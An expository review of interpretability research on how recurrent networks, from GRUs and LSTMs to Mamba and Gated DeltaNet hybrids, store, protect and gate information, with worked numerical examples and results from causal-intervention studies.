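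In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. The experimenter writes a simple program that might describe the network, such as "keep each token in its own slot", and uses it to predict the output for many pairs of base and source inputs. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$ so that the edited network gives the predicted outputs as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The alignment is scored by its interchange intervention accuracy, ideally on new pairs. In the original method, the experimenter chooses how many coordinates each variable gets, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this number too.

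Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a feedforward network that compared two pairs of objects and reported whether both pairs matched or both differed. With DAS, a program that first judges each pair separately fitted the first layer with up to 100 percent accuracy. A search over groups of units reached only 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. A rival program, in which the layer stores the identity of the first object, reached only around 50 percent with DAS.

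A successful swap is stronger evidence than successful decoding that the network uses a value, because the unchanged rest of the network must respond to the new value. Swapping a value too faint for the network to use would barely affect the output, even if a probe could read it. Giulianelli and colleagues' correction of a language model also changed its behaviour, but they chose the direction of the correction by what a probe could decode, whereas DAS chooses directions by their effect on the output.

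### How GRUs remember a sequence

Csordás and colleagues applied DAS to memory in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. Their GRUs read one to nine tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and had to repeat the tokens in order. While repeating, each network received its previous output as its next input. The networks with 48 and 64 units repeated 95 and 97 percent of test sequences without a mistake, and larger ones repeated nearly all. Csordás and colleagues edited the state just after the last token, when it had to contain the whole sequence.

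The researchers first hypothesized that each position has its own subspace, a set of directions that holds only that position's token. When this failed for networks with fewer than 512 units, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network that receives its own output as input could use these pairs by finding the one that begins with the token it has just produced, then outputting the second token. Neither hypothesis explained the smallest networks. The gates in those networks suggested that all positions might share the same directions, with the size of a token's vector marking its position.

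| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Position marked by size | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The table supports a separate subspace for each position in the largest networks, and pairs in the network with 256 units. High scores for pairs at 512 and 1,024 units are not evidence of pairs, because any network with one subspace per position also passes the test for pairs.

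To check whether the zeros for small networks reflected a weakness of DAS, Csordás and colleagues trained further GRUs that received a blank input at each step of the repetition instead of their own output. In these networks, editing pairs with DAS succeeded 95 percent of the time with 64 units, and editing single positions succeeded every time with 128 units. DAS can therefore find subspaces in small networks if they exist. The comparison also shows that how a network will read its memory affects how it learns to store information.

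In the GRU with 1,024 units, different groups of gates closed sharply at different positions. A group that stays open through the third token and then closes keeps that token, because later tokens can't overwrite it. The timing was the same for all inputs, as it should be for a gating signal. In the GRU with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so no group of units was reserved for a particular position.

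### Three tokens at three sizes

Csordás and colleagues call the small networks' code an onion representation, because the network reads it one layer at a time. They built a toy version in which each token enters the memory at 0.4 times the size of the one before. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, a, b and c, and the state has one number for each. The sequence b, a, c gives

$$h = 1 \cdot b + 0.4 \cdot a + 0.16 \cdot c = (0.4,\ 1,\ 0.16).$$

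The network outputs the token with the largest number, receives that token back as input and subtracts it at the appropriate size:

| Step | State (a, b, c) | Output | Then subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 1, 0.16) | b | 1 from b |
| 2 | (0.4, 0, 0.16) | a | 0.4 from a |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.16) | c | 0.16 from c |

The factor has to be below 0.5 so that the later tokens together can't outweigh an earlier one. To change the second token from a to c, an experimenter subtracts 0.4 from the number for a and adds it to the number for c. The state becomes (0, 1, 0.56), and the network outputs b, c, c. The number for c is now the sum of 0.4 from the second position and 0.16 from the third. No rotation can separate these two contributions, because both lie along the same direction.

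For the real GRUs, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each token and a size for each position, which could vary between units. To replace a token, they scaled the difference between the new and old token vectors by the size for that position and added it to the hidden state. GRUs with 64 units then produced the predicted sequence 87 percent of the time. When they fixed the parameters that set how size changes with position, accuracy fell to 21 percent.

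In a GRU, the gates produce these sizes. If the candidate at each step is simply the token's vector, unrolling the update shows that the token at step $j$ ends up with the weight

$$w_j = z_j \prod_{k>j} (1 - z_k).$$

The same three tokens can then leave very different memories, depending on the gates:

| Update gates at the three steps | Final weights | Tokens from largest to smallest |
|---|---|---|
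| 1, 0.286, 0.103 | 0.641, 0.256, 0.103 | original order |
| 1, 0.5, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | no order |
| 1, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.09, 0.21, 0.70 | reverse order |

The weights in the top row have the ratio 1 : 0.4 : 0.16, as in the toy model. Gates that close more slowly blur the memory and also erase or reverse the order of the tokens.

A gate that follows only timing, and so passes the test for a gating signal, can therefore also create the code in which the content is stored. In the large GRU, one can say that a subspace holds the third token without describing how the token got there. In the small GRU, gating and content can't be described separately, because a state of (0.4, 1, 0.16) means b, a, c only if the gates closed at a particular rate.

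The usual probes rarely recovered the full sequence from GRUs with 64 units. A linear probe succeeded 1 percent of the time and a nonlinear one 4 percent, while a probe that read and removed one token at a time reached 97 percent. The onion code also needs fewer directions. Giving 30 tokens their own directions in each of nine positions would take 270, far more than 64 units can keep independent, while the onion code needs only 30. But it suits reading in a fixed order, and a task that requires the fifth token first would need a different code.

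Editing by size also worked on the largest networks, even though they have separate subspaces. With 1,024 units, it succeeded 94 percent of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest it works because gates in all the networks start open and close in sequence, so sizes that fall at different rates in different units can approximate a sharp closure. A successful edit therefore shows that one description of a memory works without ruling out others.

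### A count and the phase that controls it

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) studied a task in which some of the stored information controls how the rest changes. GRUs and LSTMs read between 1 and 20 tokens and then a trigger, and had to produce the same number of response tokens followed by an end marker. A simple program for this needs two variables, Count and Phase. Count is the content, which goes up with every token before the trigger and down with every response. Phase records whether the trigger has appeared, and so determines whether the next token raises or lowers Count.

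When input and response tokens were different, swapping the learned subspaces for Count and Phase changed the number of responses largely as expected under this program. An alternative program, which counts up separately in each phase and stops when the two counts match, fit less well. The match to Count was imperfect, as swaps failed more often for large numbers and for numbers far apart. This suggests that the network represents the count as a continuous quantity rather than as 20 distinct symbols.

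In an LSTM with 20 units, two units tracked the count closely enough to look like the counter, but swapping both gave the predicted behaviour only 39.9 percent of the time, and the errors showed no consistent pattern. In an LSTM of the same size, a single learned direction reached 82.6 percent for Count and another reached 84.7 percent for Phase. Many units contributed to both directions.

This comes close to separating content from control, but the two lie along directions that share units. It is less clear whether Phase works through the gates. Grant, Goodman and McClelland didn't analyse the gates. In LSTMs, they applied DAS to the hidden state and cell state together, so the results don't show which of the two carried the count.

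The results became harder to interpret when the same token served as both input and response. Rotations then found only a weak match in GRUs. A general linear map, which can also stretch the state and use directions that are not perpendicular, fitted both the Count program and its rival with over 95 percent accuracy. The single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a flexible enough map can construct either program's variables from the other's. This kind of map fitted a third program less well, with 89.4 percent accuracy on this task and 72.2 percent on the version with different tokens.

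### Edits that work for the wrong reason

DAS searches for edits that have the predicted effect, so it may find one that works through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, involving one part of the state that doesn't affect the output and another that normally never varies.

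Suppose, for example, that unit A follows the remembered value, 1 or −1, but no other part of the network reads it. Changing unit D would change the answer, but D always stays at 0 when the network runs normally. The network stores the value it uses elsewhere. Now take the direction that combines A and D equally, and copy the component along it from a source with A at 1 into a base with A at −1. This sets A to 0 and D to 1 in the base. The answer changes as predicted, because the swap has turned the difference in A into a change in D. An experimenter would conclude that this direction stores the value, although nothing in the network reads A, and D never changes without the swap.

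Grant, Han and colleagues show that edits often produce states that the network would not reach naturally. For example, if natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the x-coordinate of one point on its edge with the y-coordinate of another can give a state $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They observed such shifts with three popular methods, including the version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace. A shift is harmless to many conclusions if it does not affect later layers, but not if it activates a normally inactive pathway. They also added a training term that keeps edited states closer to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this term reduced the shift without making the edits less accurate.

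The risk grows with the size of the state. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights, which performed at chance. DAS could not steer the small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The risk also grows with the flexibility of the map. Grant, Han and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear map can align a network with any program.

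This objection only slightly weakens the GRU results. With 64 units, the DAS search for separate positions failed completely, so it produced no false match. With 1,024 units, a false match was more likely, but groups of gates shut at successive positions, which is independent evidence because DAS played no part in producing that pattern.

In memory tasks, an experimenter can also check an edit directly by giving the network the sequence that the edit should produce and comparing the resulting state with the edited one. In the three-token example the two states are identical, since reading b, c, c also gives (0, 1, 0.56). In the example with units A and D, the check would expose the false match, because no input moves D to 1.

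### Stored plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to plan many moves ahead. Researchers have looked for such plans in an agent with three convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board, and applies the same weights around every square. The layers run three times before each move. The agent learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure.

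Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, began with linear probes. Each probe read the 32 cell-state values at one square and predicted either which way a box would next leave that square or from which direction the player would next enter it, if at all. These probes were far more accurate than similar probes given the board itself. Adding the cell-state values of the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved accuracy, so the plan for a square is stored mostly at that square.

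To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the cell state along the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When the routes were for the player itself, the edited agent solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer. When they were for a box, it did so in 56, 73 and 81 percent of cases for edits to the first, second and third layers. Edits with random vectors of similar length succeeded in 4 to 34 percent of cases on average, with large variation between vectors.

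These edits show that the stored plan guides the agent's actions, but they are weaker evidence about how long the agent keeps it. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every move, so an agent that discarded its plan immediately and recomputed it each time might respond in the same way.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested retention more directly in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, using a separately trained agent of the same design. They inspected all 96 hidden-state channels and classified 59 as path channels, which are active at squares where a box or the player will later move in a particular direction. The other 37 mostly represented the next move or the positions of objects, or had no clear meaning.

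They then cleared the values that a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current observation and the remaining channels. This removes only the channels' memory, whereas ordinary ablation disables the channels entirely.

| Channels cleared | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |
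| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

When equal numbers of channels were cleared (third row), clearing path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing the others. The number of channels cleared, 59 versus 37, therefore doesn't by itself explain the difference in harm. But clearing the other channels also did damage, so the division between the two groups is not absolute.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited single channels to make the agent choose a different move. Edits to channels for the paths of boxes succeeded 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for edits along probe directions. For the player's path, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. The player's path matters only when no box is being pushed, and including the other cases lowered both of these scores. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to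 channels that correlate with the plan without causing the agent's moves. Edits to channels for the immediate next move succeeded about 99 percent of the time, but these channels are close to the output and store very little of the plan.

### Which gates carry the plan

Neither the cell state nor the forget gate was essential to this agent from one move to the next, although the design of an LSTM suggests that the cell state should hold the plan and the forget gate should protect it. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the previous cell state with its average at the start of every move, the solve rate fell by 21.3 percent, and replacing the forget gate in the same way lowered it by 2.7 percent. When they replaced the candidate, the input gate, the output gate or the hidden state, the agent solved no levels.

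Most of the plan therefore seems to reach the next move through the hidden state, with the recurrent weights rebuilding the plan each time, much as a single cell can keep a value by rewriting it. The experiment replaced values only at the first of the three passes before each move, so the cell state may still carry information within a move.

The complete failures show that the agent needs its input and output gates, but not that those gates contain the plan, since fixing a gate across a whole layer disrupts everything the layer does. The channel-by-channel descriptions in the paper's appendix are better evidence. In one channel for upward pushes, future upward pushes were visible in the cell state, the candidate, the input gate and the output gate. In a few other path channels, they were also visible in the forget gate. The descriptions are informal and based on inspection, but many channels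 show the same pattern.

The output gate can carry content in this agent because it uses tanh instead of the logistic function, so it ranges from −1 to 1. If the squashed cell state is 0.5, an output gate of 0.8 gives a hidden state of 0.4, and one of −0.8 gives −0.4. The gate can therefore set the sign of what the rest of the network receives without changing the cell state.

One input gate seems to control when a plan becomes active. Sometimes two boxes have to pass through the same square, the first moving right and the second moving down later. The agent has long-term channels, which represent moves more than about ten steps ahead, and short-term channels for moves that come sooner. Until the first box has passed, the downward push appears only in a long-term channel. That channel keeps sending its signal to the short-term channel for downward pushes, but the short-term channel for rightward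 pushes inhibits the input gate there and keeps it closed. After the rightward push, the inhibition stops, the gate opens, and the downward plan enters its short-term channel.

The rightward channel thus stores a planned move and also controls access to another channel. The number units in the English language model combine storage and gate control in a similar way. However, Taufeeque and colleagues inferred this transfer from each channel's average contribution to the gates. They did cut connections to test a related mechanism, in which short-term channels for different directions suppress one another. When they cut the connections between two such channels, plans for two alternative routes stayed active together. A comparable test of the transfer would hold the input gate shut after the rightward push. The downward plan should then remain in the long-term channel, and the agent should be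 less likely to push down.

### Units or subspaces

Directions worked better than units in the counting LSTM, but in the Sokoban agent single channels worked at least as well as the directions found by probes. Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Saha and colleagues could separate two tasks in tanh networks only after transforming the state, while Cammarata argued that most single neurons in language models have a clear meaning.

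McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, make a case for structure spread across the whole vector. They propose that a network represents a list by pairing each item with its position:

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for the item, $r_i$ is a vector for its position, and $\otimes$ multiplies every element of one by every element of the other. $W$ and $b$ then map the result to the network's units. For example, if A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the network represents a pair of letters by their sum and their difference, CA becomes (4, 2) and CB becomes (5, 1). Changing the second letter changes both units, even though the code follows a fixed rule.

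In one test by McCoy and colleagues, a GRU read a list of letters into a single vector, and a second GRU used that vector to produce the list in reverse. They fitted the equation to these vectors and gave its output to the second GRU in place of the original. In this and other networks, the substitution changed behaviour little or not at all. Edits based on the equation also worked in large language models. After one edit, a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

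This equation can fit whether each position has its own subspace or the network uses the onion code of the small GRUs, in which the position vectors shrink to single numbers such as 1, 0.4 and 0.16. A linear readout can recover every item when the position vectors are independent, but not in the onion code. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to examine the fitted position vectors or try to edit one position at a time.

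Units in gated networks are also worth studying, whatever directions the content follows, because each gate in an LSTM or GRU multiplies a single unit. Suppose a network has to store 0.3 and 0.2, and two units hold their sum and difference, 0.5 and 0.1. If the network no longer needs the 0.2, both units should change to 0.3. Forget gates can only shrink a unit, so they can't raise the second one from 0.1 to 0.3. The network would have to add −0.2 to the first unit and 0.2 to the second, so its candidates would need to contain the number being erased. If each number had its own unit, closing one forget gate would be enough.

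Gates therefore tend to align memories with units, at least when a network has to keep and erase items independently. The GRU with 1,024 units is consistent with this, because its subspaces for different positions coincide with groups of units whose gates close at different times. The counting networks update Count and Phase throughout the task and never have to discard one while keeping the other, so they had less need for this alignment. This explanation could be tested by training the same network on two versions of a task, one in which all items expire together and one in which they expire separately. Swapping single units should work better in the second version.

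## Where current recurrent language models keep and control information

Few large language models use LSTMs today, but many contain newer kinds of recurrent layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists several model families that combine these layers with attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer access every earlier token (a word or part of a word). Jamba and Nemotron-H use Mamba layers, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use Gated DeltaNet, and Kimi Linear uses Kimi Delta Attention. These layers still write, protect and read a state, but not always with one gate per unit.

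### What writes, protects and stores

A Mamba layer has many channels and keeps a short vector of numbers for each. In slightly simplified notation, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, give the update for one channel as

$$h_t = \exp(-\Delta_t\, a) \odot h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t.$$

Here $h_t$ is the stored vector, $x_t$ is the channel's input and $y_t$ is its output. The positive constants in $a$ and the number $D$ stay fixed after training, while the layer computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the step size $\Delta_t$ from its input at every token. A small step size preserves the stored vector, and a large one replaces old content with new. If $a$ is 1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99 percent of the old value and multiplies the new value by 0.01. A step size of 3 keeps 5 percent of the old value and multiplies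 the new value by 3.

The step size therefore acts as both an input gate and a forget gate, much like the update gate of a GRU. But each entry of the stored vector has its own value of $a$, so the same step size can erase much of one entry and little of another. At a step size of 1, an entry with $a = 1$ keeps 37 percent of its content, while one with $a = 0.01$ keeps 99 percent.

xLSTM stays closer to the LSTM. Fan and colleagues, who found that it learned temporal XOR more reliably than older designs, describe its additions as exponential gates, normalisation and new forms of memory. One version stores single numbers and another stores a matrix. The input gate still writes and the forget gate still protects, but an exponential input gate has no upper limit. The version with single numbers compensates by dividing each cell by a running total of its input gate values, which fades at the same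 rate as the cell. A later write can then weaken a memory even if the forget gate stays at 1. An item written with an input gate of 1 makes up only about 5 percent of the result after another arrives with a gate of $e^3$, about 20.

Gated DeltaNet stores a matrix $S$ that links keys to values. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives its update as

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top.$$

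The decay gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the whole matrix. The write strength $\beta_t$ sets how far the layer replaces the value stored under the key $k_t$ with the new value $v_t$. *ReaDy* (2026) explains that the layer applies the decay first, then corrects the difference between the new value and the value $k_t$ retrieves. The layer reads the matrix with a later token's query vector.

Suppose the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) hold the values 3 and 5, so the state is (3, 5), and nothing decays. Writing 7 under the key (1, 0) at full strength gives (7, 5), which leaves the second value unchanged. Writing 7 under the key (0.6, 0.8) instead gives (3.72, 5.96), which changes both values. How well a stored value is preserved therefore depends on how different later keys are from its own, as well as on the decay gate.

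| Layer | What writes | What protects | What stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Step size, together with $B_t$ | Small step size | A short vector per channel |
| xLSTM | Exponential input gate | Forget gate, and weak later writes | Single numbers or a matrix |
| Gated DeltaNet | Write strength, at a chosen key | Decay gate near 1, and dissimilar later keys | A matrix |

Targeted overwriting removes one reason for memories to align with single units. In the earlier example, two units hold the sum and difference of 0.3 and 0.2, and forget gates cannot erase the 0.2 alone. A single delta-rule write with key (0.71, −0.71), value 0 and full strength can erase it, changing the state from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3), the sum and difference of 0.3 and 0. A search for memory slots in Gated DeltaNet should therefore look for key directions rather than single units.

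In Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, a layer computes its gates only from its input, whereas an LSTM layer also uses its own earlier state. Researchers looking for a gate-controlling unit like unit 1150 in the English LSTM would therefore have to look in a layer below the memory it controls.

### A branch that shares the name "gate"

Each Mamba layer also has a path that bypasses the state. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) write the layer's output as $W_o(s \otimes g)$, where $s$ is what the layer reads from its state and $g$ comes from the bypass. In this equation, $g$ multiplies $s$ after the layer has updated its state, so $g$ doesn't affect what the state keeps. They nevertheless compare $g$ to the gates that control updates in LSTMs and GRUs.

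The closest counterpart to Mamba's gate $g$ is the LSTM's output gate. The LSTM's gate also affects later writing, because the hidden state feeds back into every gate in the layer, whereas $g$ can affect only higher layers while the model reads a prompt. Gated DeltaNet also applies an output gate after reading, and *ReaDy* keeps this gate separate from the raw readout. Setting this kind of gate to zero hides a memory for one token, but a large step size in Mamba can destroy the memory.

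### What the short convolution does

Before a Mamba layer updates its state, it mixes each token with the tokens just before it, usually the previous three. This short convolution uses fixed weights and keeps no long-term memory, but an experimenter might mistake its effects for those of the state.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on a form of associative recall. Each model saw 32 pairs of keys and values, such as A 2 C 3, then one key as the query, and had to return that key's value. The largest Mamba model gave the correct answer an average probability of 90.3 percent, which fell to 4.9 percent when the researchers corrupted the relevant key. They then restored the original activity at one position between the first and second layers. In transformers, restoring it at the value brought the answer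 back, so the first layer had already attached the key to its value. In most Mamba models, only restoring it at the final query worked, which suggested that the first layer had done the whole recall in one step.

The convolution binds the key and value into a pair, and the recurrent state stores and retrieves that pair. Mamba failed to learn the task with no convolution or with one that covered only the current token, but a convolution covering two tokens was enough. Restoring only the convolution's output showed that information about the key travelled through the position of the next key in nine of the ten models that had learned the task to a useful degree. In the sequence A 2 C 3, the convolution at C can cover A, 2 and C, so a single write there can store A together with 2.

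This separates binding from storage, but it does not show what determines whether a pair enters the state, since Arora and colleagues did not alter the step sizes. The convolution is also not always essential. On a second task, in which related symbols could be several tokens apart, the largest Mamba model without a convolution assigned the right answer an average probability of 93.4 percent. It had learned a two-layer method like the transformer's.

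### Following a name through Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a pretrained Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Each prompt introduced three friends and stopped just before naming the one who was being given something by the other two. For example, when Lauren and Isaac were giving a necklace to their friend Lucas, the model had to continue with "Lucas". It was right about 96 percent of the time.

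Replacing a layer's input with its input from a prompt with different names hurt performance most at layers 0 and 39. The researchers then stopped all layers from moving the relevant information between tokens, and restored this ability one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Every resulting set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39, but 82 percent of the sets did not include layer 0. Layer 0 therefore seems to process each token mostly separately.

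In layer 39, the convolution moved each name one token forward, where it entered the state. The researchers then replaced the state with one from another prompt and found that the answer depended on the state from the token after the name through to the end of the prompt. This is good evidence that the state stores the name, and it rules out the possibility that the convolutions alone carried it. Each convolution in this model reaches back only two tokens, because the weight for the third is always zero, but 48 in a row could carry information across 96 tokens, enough to span the prompt.

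To change the stored name, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso subtracted the average activity for one name from the input to layer 39's state and added the average for another. The model then preferred the new name more than 95 percent of the time. This shows that the input to the state specifies the name. However, the layer also computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from this input, so the edit changes the gate along with the content and does not separate their effects.

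The researchers also plotted the step sizes and did not find them very informative. This result is weak evidence against gating by step size, because a pattern across many channels might not be visible in a plot. A direct test would change only the step sizes. If they control access to the memory, setting them near zero in layer 39 just after "Lucas" should prevent the name from being stored. Raising them at a later filler word should erase a stored name, even though the edit contains no information about any name.

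### Facts in the weights and facts in the text

A prompt that ends "Michael Jordan professionally played" does not contain the word "basketball", so the model has to supply it from its weights. The name "Lucas", by contrast, has to come from the text, and only this kind of memory depends on writing and protecting a state.

Sharma and colleagues mostly studied the first kind. They tested 400 facts in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters by copying activity from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another. Copying had the most effect at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. They could also insert a false fact by changing one weight matrix, most successfully the output matrix $W_o$. Such an edit affects every later text, so it is not evidence of how the model gates a memory within one text.

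The subject's identity must still travel from the subject's tokens to the end of the prompt. To block this transfer, Sharma and colleagues replaced the input to the convolution and the state with an average at those tokens, in windows of ten layers. Across 700 facts, the probability of the right answer dropped when the windows covered early layers and again around layers 43 to 48. They interpret the second drop as the model passing the subject on to later tokens. Their method blocks the convolution and the state together, so it locates the layers but doesn't show which of the two carries the subject.

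In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) removed only the subject's contribution to the last token through the state, using 672 facts and three kinds of Mamba model. They also sorted channels by their fixed decay constants. Removing this contribution from only the slowest-decaying third of channels did about as much damage as removing it from all of them, while removing it from the fastest third had little or no effect.

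This links long-range transfer to slow decay, which is expected because a channel that forgets quickly has little to pass on. The result doesn't follow from decay rates alone, though, because even a fast channel can keep most of its contents if the step size is small. An entry that keeps 10 percent of its value at a step size of 1 keeps 79 percent over a stretch whose step sizes add up to 0.1. Either the step sizes were not this small between the subject and the end of the prompt, or the fast channels held nothing useful. Endy and colleagues call this analysis correlational and note that their method can't explain the role of gating or convolution. One of their knockouts also raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, regardless of its original value, and they could not say why.

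*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found that Falcon Mamba 7B recalled items near the beginning and end of a sequence better than those in the middle. Fixed decay alone also fits this result poorly, because a memory that faded at a constant rate would favour only the latest items. The early items must have been better protected or stored more strongly at first, but recall accuracy can't show which.

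### Replacing a single write

Young trained a sparse autoencoder and used it to intervene on individual writes in Qwen3.5-0.8B. This network learns a dictionary of patterns and describes each state with a few of them. Each pattern pairs one key direction with one value direction, as a Gated DeltaNet write does, so Young could remove a write, insert the matching pattern and let the model continue.

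The pattern kept the model's predictions closer to normal than deleting the write did in 92.4 percent of cases, measured at 4,851 positions in one head (a part of a layer with its own matrix) in each of three layers. Random patterns usually did worse than deletion. The learned patterns beat deletion 88.1 percent of the time in a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, but only 48 percent of the time, no better than chance, at one head of the larger Qwen3.5-4B.

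Young also derived a formula for how a small addition to the matrix changes the score of a later word. The formula multiplies three factors: the product of all decay gates since the write, the match between the stored key direction and the later query, and the match between the stored value and the word. The first factor is the same kind of product that determines how much of an old candidate survives in an LSTM. For eight patterns in one head, the formula explained a median of 98 percent of the variance in the measured effects, with no fitted parameters.

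The formula separates protection from content, which none of the Mamba studies achieved. But Young changed only the content and read the gates from the running model. Lowering the decay gates after a write and checking whether the write's effect shrinks by the predicted amount would test protection directly. The formula also ignores overwriting, so it works best when later keys differ from the stored one. It failed in Mamba-2 and the larger Qwen model. Even in the small Qwen model, when Young used it to choose new writes, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 84.6 percent of the time but predicted its size poorly.

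### When attention holds the items

The recurrent layers of a hybrid model don't have to store everything, because attention keeps a separate record of every token. In a model with 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and eight attention layers, *Tandem* (2026) reports that the recurrent state takes up 50.25 MiB however long the prompt is, while the attention record grows by 32 KiB per token and becomes larger than the state after about 1,600 tokens. The fixed size limits how much the recurrent state can store. In a synthetic recall task, *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) found that Gated DeltaNet's performance declined once it had to hold more than a limited number of associations.

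Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what each kind of memory contributes in Qwen3.5-4B and the Mamba hybrid Falcon-H1-3B. After a model had read a context, they kept only its attention record or only its recurrent state, then asked a question. The models retained 64 to 98 percent of their normal accuracy at looking up exact items with only the attention record, and none with only the recurrent state. The result was reversed for an instruction to answer in a particular language, where the recurrent state alone preserved 70 to 80 percent of normal accuracy and the attention record alone about 1 percent. With only the attention record, a model told to answer in French could name the language it was supposed to use but still answered in English.

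Erasing one memory leaves the model in an unusual condition, so the researchers also combined the attention record from one context with the recurrent state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and its own language instruction. On at least 99 percent of items, the answer took its value from the first context and its language from the second. This double dissociation is evidence of two separate stores, but it does not separate a store from its gates. "Controls" in the paper's title refers to control over the style of the answer, not over what enters memory.

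The result also shows that a trained model doesn't necessarily use its architecture's ability to store something. The small Mamba models recalled exact pairs through their recurrent state, and the name-tracking model kept names in its recurrent state. In the hybrids, attention handles these tasks instead, much as a Neural Turing Machine's controller can take over from its memory matrix.

In another experiment, the recurrent layers determined which stored item attention would retrieve. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one value. They then copied the output of one block of three recurrent layers from one prompt to another. In one test, they changed a dictionary value from "red" to "yellow" and replaced the block's output at that word with its output for "red". In the other, they replaced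 the block's output at the final token with its output from a prompt that asked about a different key.

| Block whose output they copied | Answer follows the copied value | Answer follows the other question |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 98% | 0% |
| Layers 16 to 18 | 0% | 99% |

One block affects what the items are and the other affects which item the model retrieves, which is another double dissociation. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the first block with a linear projection that handled each token separately and had no memory, accuracy stayed at 100 percent, so the first block is not the store. That block passes on the identity of each word, and an attention layer just above layers 16 to 18 looks up the answer. Layers 16 to 18 act like an output gate in PBWM or a read key in a Neural Turing Machine, because they select an item without containing it.

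Accuracy alone would not have shown the effect of removing layers 16 to 18. It stayed at 100 percent because later attention layers compensated, but the share of attention that the layer just above them placed on the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06.

The short convolution complicates the interpretation here too. The prompts ended with a phrase such as "The value of mango is" and a formatting mark, so the key was only two tokens before the position that Zeng and colleagues edited. A convolution covering four tokens could carry the key to that position without the recurrent state. However, they report that transplanting the block's recurrent state also redirected retrieval, which a convolution alone would not explain.

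Neither block controls writing the way an input gate does. The attention record keeps an entry for every token, relevant or not, so for exact items the model only has to select what to read.

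## Networks trained on gating tasks from neuroscience

PBWM has hand-built gates, so it cannot show whether a network without them would learn to gate. Other researchers have since given gating tasks to networks with different designs. The most detailed study used a transformer, which has no gates for working memory and keeps every past token available.

### The reference-back task with two registers

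Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory*, turned the task that Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank had given to people into text. Two registers replace the categories of letters and symbols, and the words "store" and "ignore" replace the coloured frames. Each item consists of an instruction, a register and a symbol. The network first reports whether the symbol matches the one now in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. In this short sequence, register 0 starts with A and register 1 with B:

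| Item | Instruction | Register | Symbol | Contents before (0, 1) | Correct answer | Contents after (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store | 0 | D | A, B | different | D, B |
| 2 | store | 0 | C | D, B | different | C, B |
| 3 | store | 1 | D | C, B | different | C, D |
| 4 | ignore | 0 | D | C, D | different | C, D |
| 5 | ignore | 0 | C | C, D | same | C, D |

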